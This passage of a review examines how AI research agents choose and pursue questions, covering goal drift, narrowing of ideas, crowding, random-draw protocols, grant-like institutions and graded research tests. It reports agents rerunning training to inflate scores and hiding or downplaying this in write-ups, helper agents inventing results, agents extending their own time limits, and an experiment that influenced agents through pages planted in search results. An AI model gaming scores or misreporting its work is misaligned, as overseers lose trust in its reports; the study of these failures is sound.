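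| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | As in run 6 | 4 of 15 on AI behaviour or research practice | Reuse of archived training curves |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 on computer systems, none on AI | Document retrieval |
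| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, and a hint to find or help solve societal problems with open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS chemicals in drinking water |

The change in run 11 is much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Run 10 used nearly the same area setting as run 9, and the agent repeated seven of its earlier candidates though it could not see them. Run 11 used the same model, but none of its candidates matched any from runs 9 and 10. However, Fujimura also changed other instructions for run 11, including one that told the agent not to take its topics from the run's resource limits.

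The effect of naming different readers is less clear. With the same intended readers, 16 of Claude's 19 candidates were about AI behaviour or research practice, compared with 4 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15. With different readers, GPT-6.1 Sol's count fell from 4 to none, which could be chance. The choice of model may have mattered more than the wording.

The sentence that asked the agent about societal problems predictably led it to propose societal problems, and so settled much of the choice of research question. A person who carefully reviewed all 15 candidates in run 11 would have been choosing among societal problems, without seeing what a different sentence would have produced. She would have had more influence by writing the sentence. She could also have compared several versions quickly, since the agent took only 33 to 72 minutes to choose a question in the final runs.

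People can also influence the research question by accident. In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned storage, caching, compression or duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's storage and computing. In run 13, Claude received instructions in Japanese and built 14 of its 15 candidates around Japanese data and institutions, which GPT-6.1 Sol had not done. Fujimura argues that leaving the question to an AI makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable". That is true of a sentence written to set the area, but not of a storage limit that influences the question unintentionally.

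Human selection still played a part, because Fujimura revised the instructions after seeing what earlier versions produced. The final wording came out of 13 rounds of judgement about which questions were worth asking. What an agent would choose with no framing remains largely unknown, because only the first run left the research area open. In that run, the agent picked an exercise in classical probability and finished in 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

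### Station and its supervisor

Du and Chung designed Station around the worry that agents without a score will drift to easy questions and then argue that those questions matter. They call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Each run starts with three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and one GPT agent. They choose their own directions, order experiments from a coding assistant, write papers for a shared archive and send one another messages. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent acts once per tick. Two mechanisms are meant to keep the agents at difficult work:

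- The Supervisor is a GPT agent that has published at least one paper in the archive. Every other agent must send it a proposal and commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor refuses nearly all requests to change direction early. It may not run experiments, suggest topics or propose research questions.
- Meta Reflection interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. GPT-5.5 takes over for three turns, plays an outside human expert and criticises the agent's recent work.

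Station bans only the Supervisor from proposing directions. Some of the reflection prompts ask GPT-5.5 to think of new ideas, pick a subproblem or write a 60-tick plan for the agent to follow. The agents therefore still receive direction, and it comes from the same model for all of them.

For the main test, Du and Chung took the research questions from three recent conference papers and hid the findings. Station recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average. OpenAI's multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4 percent, and a version of The AI Scientist recovered 14.4 to 20.6 percent, depending on the model. On the one task where Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, Station's recovery rate fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, still far above the other systems' 6 to 19 percent. Most of Station's advantage on that task therefore came from something else, perhaps the mixture of models. Persistence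 is also a doubtful explanation for the overall result, because Station had already recovered 61.2 percent after 100 ticks.

The agents also favored goals they could measure, even when nobody had given them a score. When one task asked how a type of neural network represents time, they often worked on improving the network's memory performance and neglected the explanation that the question asked for. On another task, one of the original paper's authors rated 24 proposals that went beyond its findings and gave 75 percent of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on minor details. These ratings are one person's opinion of alternatives to their own work, and Chung is a co-author of the same paper.

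Two further tasks had no hidden answer. People still chose the questions, suggested general directions and picked out the promising findings. One question concerned subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for cats passes it to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The agents found that the preference transfers best when the set of added weights is of intermediate size. Other researchers independently reported the same pattern, but a later study found that it disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each size. The agents also found that adding weights only to the network's early layers raised the share of cat answers from 4 to 30 percent. This second main finding has held up better so far, and Du and Chung confirmed the effect with four other animals.

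The second question was how to stop models that read images from describing things that aren't there. The agents halved the output of part of the last two layers, which raised one model's correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 percentage points, though a different model gained 12.7.

### Research goal drift

An agent can also change its question without deciding to, which Wang and colleagues call research goal drift. In their example, an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up with benchmarks for prompt wording. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the agent is no longer working on its original question. In teams, an agent may put its own role ahead of the shared task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a checker that focuses so much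 on admitting only answers beyond doubt that it neglects the overall task.

For research tasks, Wang and colleagues base their periodic reminders on an explicit record of the original question, the current hypotheses, the evidence for and against them, and what the agent has established. The system flags any search that looks too different from the original question, and the agent may adopt a new question only after justifying it with evidence and getting explicit confirmation.

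They have not tested this, and other work suggests that reminders may not be enough. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) let agents pursue one goal in a simulation and then replaced it in their standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal, apparently because their own earlier actions outweighed it. A fresh reminder might work better than silently editing the instructions. More memory would probably not help, since *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites evidence that agents drift even with more room for context. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents lost track of instructions when the system condensed their working text. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent reread an earlier message after such condensing, treated it as if it had just arrived, and gave itself as much as 260 seconds of extra time.

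In a more encouraging case, an agent in Station was studying how a game-playing program represents walls and corridors, although the question was how the program plans. Meta Reflection flagged the mismatch, and the agent turned to the boxes that the program has to move. People could also notice such a mismatch if they could see the goal next to the work. *Atlas* (2026) proposes showing them together, with links from the research goal to each finding and decision.

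Any such remedy has to distinguish drift from discovery. Wang and colleagues would allow a new question when the evidence shows that the old one was badly posed. Under that rule, Spencer would have had to keep working on radar, because his melted chocolate was not evidence that anything was wrong with it. A similarity check can also fail in the opposite way, by missing drift, because a study of prompt wording can use nearly all the words of a question about the limits of reasoning. Requiring confirmation is more useful, provided that whoever confirms the change can recognise a better question.

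### "Interesting" as a learned proxy

An agent can't identify a better research question by novelty alone. A page of random letters is new, but as *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) notes, not all novel things are interesting. In a maze, a search for new behaviour will eventually reach the exit because the number of places to go is limited. Research has no such limit, so an agent needs some way to decide what is worth pursuing. *OMNI* (2023) proposed asking large pretrained models, which have learned from human writing what people find interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that this makes open-ended systems increasingly practical.

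The objection is that a model's rating of how interesting a question is then becomes one more score, and a proxy learned largely from the past. Stanley and Lehman argued that the first steps towards a great discovery often look unrelated to it, but a model trained on published papers will tend to favour questions that resemble earlier good ones. The AI Scientist also filters out ideas that are too close to existing work, so questions that score well and pass the filter are likely to resemble known papers without duplicating them.

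Fujimura's results fit this account, since the agent selected for novelty and non-obviousness and the reviewers still found little novelty. But the reviewers were also language models, trained on much the same text as the agent, and might have given low marks to a question that was ahead of its time.

Human scientists also learn their taste from earlier work, but they disagree with one another, and experiments prove some of them wrong. Station tries to reproduce the disagreement by mixing models and by telling agents to adopt the outlook of a leading researcher, though that outlook is also one the field already admires. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) give agents cancer data but no question. Other agents review the findings for significance and originality, among other things, and only the best-rated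 enter an archive on which later work builds. If the reviewers undervalue a kind of finding, it stays out of the archive, and later work can't build on it and show that they were wrong.

Goodhart's law is a reason for an agent to use its judgements of what is interesting only to discard trivial questions, and to leave the choice among the rest to a person or to chance. None of the three systems does this. Fujimura's agent picks the question with the highest total score, which comes entirely from the agent's own ratings.

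## Many agents choosing topics at once, and proposals for directing them

If a thousand agents running on the same language model each choose the question they rate highest, as Fujimura's agent did, many may choose the same one without knowing that others have too. A laboratory with that many agents has to consider how its topics are spread as well as how good each one is.

### Ideas that stay near their starting papers

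*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares agents' ideas with human papers from the same research areas. An earlier version covered 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning. The current version covers 219,655 ideas in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power.

Tang and Yang tested five set-ups (a single prompt and four agent systems, including The AI Scientist) with five language models. In each run, the agent received five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and had to propose a new idea. The agent systems could search for further papers, but only those available when the starting papers came out. Every prompt included a request for novelty, and one specified ideas "unlike anything seen before".

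An embedding model then turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two ideas is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical texts have a distance of 0.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
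| Average distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other two rows are later papers that cite at least one of them. Agents' ideas were closer together in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. GPT-5.4 produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the four smaller open models, so the more capable model's output was not more varied here.

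The second comparison is unfair to the agents. They had to build on all five papers, while a human paper counts as a successor even if it only cites one of the five in passing for a method. Such papers will be further from the five on average, however adventurous the researchers are. The first comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because an agent that combines five papers tends to produce an idea somewhere between them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4 percent of generated ideas recombined elements of the papers supplied.

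Duplicates also barely change the average distance. If a set of 100 ideas contains 50 different ones, each appearing twice, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs are identical. The average distance is then just 1 percent lower than it would be without duplicates, though half the work is redundant. Tang and Yang's gap of 7.5 percent therefore reflects the range of ideas but doesn't show how often agents repeat each other, which may be very often. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) cite a 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which only about 5 percent of 4,000 generated ideas were not duplicates.

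Newer models may propose a wider range of ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models derived from the scientists' own preprints. Models that answer at once produced similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied ones. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting, which people do more freely. Evans also reports that in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, null claims fell sharply and the range of ideas shrank after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, but much else in science changed over those years.

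Hao, Xu, Li and Evans reached a similar conclusion in their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They studied human scientists' use of AI tools in general. The paper supports the worry that individual scientists can become more productive while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics, but it can't show what agents do when they choose topics themselves.

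### Better papers in crowded fields

Agents might also have a reason to choose topics that others have already worked on. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) used a University of Zurich project in which agents write economics papers that compete in a tournament with papers from leading journals. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judges each match. Zampa asked whether a paper does better when many existing papers are on similar topics.

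The measure of density, called literature support, uses the paper's 100 nearest neighbours among about 1.7 million economics abstracts:

support = (1 ÷ 100) × Σ exp((s − 1) ÷ τ)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the paper's abstract and a neighbour's, and τ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution shrinks as s falls. With τ at 0.1, Zampa's main setting, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with similarity 0.7 adds 0.05.

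Among 928 AI-written papers, one standard deviation more support was associated with a rating 45.0 points higher in Elo, the rating system used in chess (95 percent interval 6.9 to 83.1). On the standard Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 56 percent of matches against an otherwise equal paper. Human papers averaged 480 points higher than AI papers, so a familiar topic makes up little of the difference.

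For the 41 human papers, the estimate was 10.8 points, with an interval from −34.3 to 56.0. Zampa takes the lack of a clear effect as a sign that agents actually write better papers on familiar topics, since a judge biased toward familiar topics should also favour human papers on them. The inference is weak, because the human interval includes 45.0. Zampa's direct estimate of the difference between the two groups was distinguishable from zero on a more cautious rating but not on Elo. Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive and recommends human judges.

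Under either explanation, ranking agents' papers with a model like this one would push a laboratory towards crowded topics, because papers on those topics would score higher. The laboratory could not tell from the scores alone whether the papers were better or the model favoured familiar topics.

### 120 agents and about 60 projects

Averroes Labs tested crowding more directly by having 120 frontier agents each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that their choices were as crowded as if the agents had been split evenly over about 60 projects, and that human researchers spread out far more. Researchers usually calculate such a figure from the chance that two agents choose the same project. If Fantl did the same, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents matched. If the chance of a match stayed the same, 12,000 agents would be as crowded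 as if 200 of them were on each project.

This can happen even when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose ten agents are each choosing among ten projects of equal value. The first has a 30 percent chance of success, the next 28 percent, and so on down to 12 percent. The agents are copies that would all approach a given project the same way, so a second agent on a project adds nothing.

An agent working alone should take the best project. If ten copies of it all do so, they succeed or fail together and can expect to solve 0.30 projects, the same as one agent. With one agent on each project, they can expect to solve 2.10. Even if their attempts were independent, ten agents on the best project would have a 97 percent chance of solving it (1 − 0.7¹⁰), for an expected 0.97 projects solved, which is less than half of 2.10.

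The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that human scientists' wish for personal credit can help solve this problem. A scientist who wants to be first has a reason to avoid a crowded project. Suppose the agents in the example can see which projects the others are on, and agents on the same project share the credit equally. The agent on the worst project would gain by joining the best one, which raises its expected credit from 0.12 to 0.15, and after that no agent gains by moving. An agent told to do useful research has no such wish for credit, and often can't see what other agents are doing.

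| How the ten agents choose | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Each takes the best project | 0.30 |
| Each draws at random, with weights proportional to the chance of success | 1.40 |
| Each seeks credit and can see where the others are | 1.98 |
| Someone assigns one agent to each project | 2.10 |

The random draw needs no communication and still gets two-thirds of what perfect assignment would, but the average agent works on a project with a 23 percent chance of success instead of 30 percent. Spreading out does better in this example because the projects are of similar quality. If one problem mattered far more than the others, and separate attempts at it could succeed independently, most of the agents should work on it.

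Evidence on the harm from lost variety comes from tasks smaller than a whole research field. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) changed agents' prompts so that their first ideas for data-science competitions were less varied, and the share of competitions in which the agents won medals fell by 6.9 to 8.4 percentage points. For whole fields, there is only Anthropic's general warning that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted global outcomes.

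### The Averroes protocol

Averroes Labs recommends the random draw, in a letter addressed to agents:

1. Split the field into five to ten options, with two or three example projects under each.
2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, judging by the examples. Do not lower the weight because the option seems crowded.
3. Draw one option with a real random number generator.
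4. Split that option in the same way and draw again, until what remains is a single question that a first experiment could test.

With this method, the same 120 agents spread as widely as if their choices had been split evenly across about 890 projects. The improvement came from the draw, since listing options and then taking the favourite did not clearly help.

The third step is there because a language model can't reliably pick at random on its own. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, forty copies of one Claude model were asked for a number from 1 to 100, and all answered 37. When asked for a number that few others would choose, 18 of 40 answered 60. Most had looked for a source of randomness and derived a number from a session identifier, but all of them had the same identifier. Copies with private randomness, such as a token of their own or access to a command line, chose the same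 number about as often as expected by chance.

Fantl limits the advice to agents that choose their own direction in a broad field, and tells an agent with a specific question to keep to that question. Averroes Labs could not measure what is lost when the draw sends agents to projects they rate lower. Another limit is that the lists come from the agents, so a project that no copy thinks of stays undone whatever the result of the draw.

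The letter also tested whether agents could be influenced without involving their operators. Averroes Labs asked about 5,300 agents to find a research direction, put a link to the letter among their search results, and tried about 50 versions. Among agents running GPT-6 Astra, 4 of 20 carried out the protocol with one title and 15 of 16 with another. Agents tended to skip versions that gave orders, and OpenAI's agents often replied that a web page has no authority over their task. None of 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened the letter.

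That caution is reassuring, but it did not stop friendly advice from influencing the agents. The draw still lets each agent decide the options for itself, but a page could use the same methods to recommend a particular topic. Anyone who can get a well-titled page into an agent's search results may be able to influence what it studies, and a person who reads only the final paper would not find out.

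### Grants instead of assignments

Asaria and colleagues, of the company Transformer Lab, think a letter is not enough. They argue that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not anyone designs how, and cite the July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's security tests organised themselves. They reject a planner, an agent that tells all the others what to do, because it would have to know in advance which questions will prove productive. They also reject a swarm with no institutions, because its agents duplicate work and follow the crowd. They propose instead to imitate the way human science distributes money.

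The basic unit is the principal investigator, a lasting agent with its own memory, record and tolerance for risk. Some are mavericks that propose unusual work, some build on existing results, and some are sceptics that try to refute them. They belong to labs, which share one pool of computing credit:

1. A call for proposals states a brief, a budget and a time limit, and goes to certain labs.
2. Each investigator in those labs writes a proposal or declines. A refusal must give its reasons, and the system keeps it on record.
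3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one on method, one on value for money and one on boldness.
4. The best proposals get grants. Each winning investigator then directs a group of about a hundred agents.

One person, the mayor, governs all this by writing the calls, choosing which labs to invite, instructing the judges, and setting the size of the pool. The mayor may pursue a broad direction through a series of calls but does not assign tasks to investigators.

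Asaria and colleagues also want agents to have a purpose instead of a goal. A goal is an outcome, and a capable agent may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. A purpose, such as advancing a field, lets a negative result or a reasoned decision to stop count as success. They asked one group of agents for a proof that people could check by hand, in a branch of mathematics where the known bounds depend on computer search. The agents found no proof, did not invent one, and reported where each technique stalls. That is the right behaviour, but agents with an ordinary goal might have been just as honest, and the researchers did not run the same test on them.

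Their running version, Research City, has involved about ten thousand agents. Labs filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens became projects. The mayor's first call was only for better pretraining of language models, the long first stage of training. The labs settled on "growth", which builds a model from a smaller trained one. An early lab measured a small gain but couldn't say whether the smaller model's training should count against the computing budget. Later, a lab with no stake in that result rebuilt the experiment, counted all the computing the growth method used, and reported the same quality with about 30 percent less computing.

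Nobody had assigned that check, and Asaria and colleagues suggest that to assign it, a planner would have had to realise beforehand that the accounting was the problem. But other labs that tested the same claim did not all agree, and no outside reviewer has examined the papers. Nobody has yet compared Research City with a planner or a swarm given the same computing. Asaria and colleagues cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than 16 independent agents on the same budget.

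Research City has not clearly solved narrowing either. The call named no technique, yet the labs converged on one. The mayor then wrote each new call in response to their papers, so the calls narrowed too. This may have been a sensible focus on a promising result, or the labs may simply have followed their first success. The boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges, and Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

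The mayor "assigns no tasks" but still influences the research question, because a call for better pretraining excludes malaria as firmly as an order would. The judges' instructions matter too, since investigators may decline a call but can't fund themselves. Asaria and colleagues point out that a society able to improve its own institutions could rewrite the calls, invitations and review, which are all text. It could not enlarge the pool of computing, so they regard computing as the natural point of human control. That control would let humans stop the research, but would not by itself let them redirect it.

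Some evidence from simulated markets supports their preference for institutions over instructions. Enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent, while a written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. The Averroes letter did work on many agents even though it was only text, perhaps because an agent loses little by drawing lots, whereas colluding in a market is profitable.

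### Priorities set by people, methods by agents

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) divides decisions between people and agents more explicitly. People keep authority over collective goals and acceptable risks, and agents decide how to pursue the goals.

The argument starts from how research grants work now. Because capable researchers are scarce, a funder judges together whether a problem deserves attention, whether the approach is good and whether the team can carry it out. Agents make it possible to separate these judgements. Institutions under human control could set research goals and assign resources to them. Agents would form hypotheses, try competing approaches and coordinate among themselves, and rewards would go to independently confirmed progress.

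Törnberg would also separate two decisions that journals combine: whether a claim is sound and whether it deserves attention. A journal for agents could accept any sound result, including replications and failures, and use significance only to rank them. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their judgements before seeing one another's.

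This plan gives people firmer control over the question than Research City does, but rewards for confirmed progress would again draw agents towards whatever is easy to confirm. Törnberg acknowledges this and adds open-ended exploration and ways to revise the goals. Somebody then has to decide how much exploration to allow and what it should cover, which is the problem Asaria and colleagues' calls and grants are meant to solve.

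There is less evidence for Törnberg's proposal than for Research City. Törnberg proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, but has not run them. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a working journal for agents that implements several of the principles but not human priority-setting. Törnberg says that even the proposed experiments would leave the central question open, because they can test whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

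### Polanyi's republic with near-identical citizens

Both proposals revive an old dispute about who should direct science. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case against direction in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. They get nowhere if each takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, and if a supervisor dictates every step, they can do little more than the supervisor could alone. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever one adds a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. In the same way, scientists choose problems that suit their abilities, based on what others have just published. Polanyi concluded that an authority could cripple the advance of science but not steer it.

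*A Society of Researchers* cites Polanyi for the claim that knowledge of promising questions is dispersed. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) presents a team of agents without a central planner, which is closer to Polanyi's jigsaw. According to a summary of the paper, the agents read a shared record of successes and failures, form groups around promising hypotheses, criticise proposals before using computing resources on them, and regroup when progress stalls.

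Polanyi's argument relies on the helpers being different people. A chemist who has spent twenty years working with particular compounds knows things about them that no committee could collect. Copies of one model begin with the same knowledge, so before any work starts, a planner running on that model knows as much as all its workers together. The agents learn different things once they run their own experiments, but most of what they learn is in files that a planner can read.

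Mutual adjustment also works less well, because ten copies that see the same new piece in the puzzle are likely to reach for the same next one, much as forty copies of Claude all answered 37. Open communication can make this worse. In models of human research communities, which both proposals cite, groups that share every result at once tend to agree too early, sometimes on the wrong answer. Research City therefore holds conferences at intervals. Polanyi's scientists could change course whenever a colleague published, whereas the Supervisor in Du and Chung's Station keeps agents on one direction for a while.

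Polanyi also expected scientists to catch one another's mistakes, since each can judge work in related fields. If they share the same errors, their agreement is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

Part of the argument still holds. Nobody can predict which questions will be fruitful, and a planner that runs on the same model as its workers can't either. This is a reason to try many things, but a planner could do that too, by choosing questions at random. So unlike Polanyi's point about dispersed knowledge, it does not favour self-government over planning.

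The rest of the argument could still hold if agents became less alike. Research City tries to make them differ by giving them lasting memories, separate roles and different tolerances for risk. Mixing models seems to help only somewhat. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas was 0.554 for the agents, 0.599 for the human papers and 0.570 for ideas from different models, so mixing models closes about a third of the gap. Agents with years of separate experience might differ much more, but nobody has run a population of them long enough to find out.

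### Which people should set the priorities

Polanyi's helpers are given a puzzle to solve, whereas Kitcher asked who should choose the problems science works on. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he calls science well ordered if its agenda matches what representatives of society's different viewpoints would agree on after learning from experts what was possible and listening to one another's needs. This is an ideal for judging real institutions. Kitcher opposed letting uninformed voters choose research projects, which he thought would be a tyranny of the ignorant.

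A defender of Polanyi would object that the benefits of research are too unpredictable for anyone to order them in advance, as the microwave oven's origin in radar suggests. This objection is strong against a public body that picks experiments, but weaker against one that divides effort between tropical diseases and better language models, because someone makes that decision anyway. In Research City, the mayor made that decision by writing the first call.

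Agents also remove a practical obstacle to Kitcher's ideal. A government that wants more malaria research can't turn physicists into parasitologists, so what gets studied depends partly on which experts already exist. General-purpose agents can change fields when somebody rewrites a call, at least where the work needs only data and computing, so a person's choice of priority takes effect almost at once. It also meets less resistance than it would from human scientists, who can work slowly or leave if they think a priority is foolish. The refusals recorded in Research City restore a little of that resistance, as long as the mayor reads them.

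Three groups might set the priorities. The owners of the computing power can act at once and bear the cost, but they have reason to favour profitable questions, and one company could own an entire population of agents. Scientists know best what is feasible, but Evans found that they reward ideas resembling their own and value probability over novelty, so a panel made up only of scientists might reinforce the narrowing it was meant to correct. The wider public has the best claim where the research spends public money or puts people at risk, but it needs expert help, and Kitcher's ideal includes no procedure for consulting it.

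Törnberg argues that people who set priorities must be accountable to those affected, but doesn't say through which body. Asaria and colleagues leave open which institution should decide how fast a self-improving society improves and who benefits. A workable division might have representatives of the public set the split between broad research areas, scientists rule out what can't be done, and agents draw lots among the remaining projects. Each group would decide what it is best placed to judge, and none would need to predict which project will succeed. Nobody has tried this with research agents, and the owners of the computing power would have to give up a choice they now make alone.

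## Open questions given to agents and graded by people who knew the answer

In autoresearch and in Anthropic's studies of gradable alignment problems, agents got a question and a score to raise. Most research questions have no such score, so the agent's work has to be read and judged. Fujimura used other language models for this. Someone who already knows the answer can judge better, and a group led from Princeton University found such people among researchers who had finished a paper but not yet published it.

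### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, uses a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper to answer it. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same submissions to two committees, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

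The group used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Their authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The personas question was about a chatbot's stable habits of behaviour, such as being formal or cautious. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights. It had to produce a method, show whether the traits were independent, and test their effect on some behaviour it had not trained for.

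The detector question was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new data differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design a detector that catches serious drops without access to the right answers and ignores harmless changes in the data. The detector also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

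Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions through OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it start helper agents). Each run had web access, $3,000 for model fees, separate credit for graphics processors and, in the end, six days. One helper acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper, and the agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. The agents did all the research engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

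The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The personas paper conceded that changing the weights worked no better than an existing way of steering the model once both had the same capacity. But its reviewer, David Africa, found one result significant: a model could pick up the style of misaligned answers without giving very misaligned ones. The detector paper claimed that no signal inside the model would help, and instead offered a test that used only the model's outputs. This test beat two published detectors on artificial changes in the data, but on real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

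### What went wrong in the two runs

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure, beginning with poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 42 hours of exploration. After five hours the first method showed some basic positive results, and the agent dropped the other two. It had no score, so it made one by counting how many of the model's words came from a list typical of each trait. Africa pointed out that this was potentially circular, because the agent had trained the model on text full of such words.

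The agents also did not respond creatively to criticism. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". It mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims. Africa saw the same in the personas run, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

Neither agent started again when its approach failed. The detector agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then changed its goal from building a detector to arguing that nobody could build one. The instructions may have encouraged this, since the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had none worth writing.

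The fourth failure was poor awareness of resources. The personas agent used just over a third of its budget for model fees and the detector agent used about 40 percent, although both could check their spending at any time. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions they had acknowledged earlier. Both papers ran to a tenth page, and NeurIPS can reject a paper unread for exceeding the nine-page limit. Each agent had a paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool, but one never used it.

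The failures did not include cheating. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, gave it the lowest possible grade but called its honesty commendable.

### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

Agents behaved less well when they had a score to beat. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on. The score measured the improvement, but people had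 to check whether the technique was new and the gain was real.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part. Even that 15 percent seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 percent.

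Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones, which requires no new research idea. Karpathy's agent may have kept its lucky random seed in good faith, but these two recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

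Two newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper but still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. Fable 5 also fell short of the published result, even though Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

Fable 5's scores may understate its ability. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened the model's prompts for AI engineering and other topics, and refused the flagged ones or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Sol's result is therefore a better indication of what an unrestricted model could do.

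### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch has also tried to automate its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they expect of human work. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

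A November round with newer models produced similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

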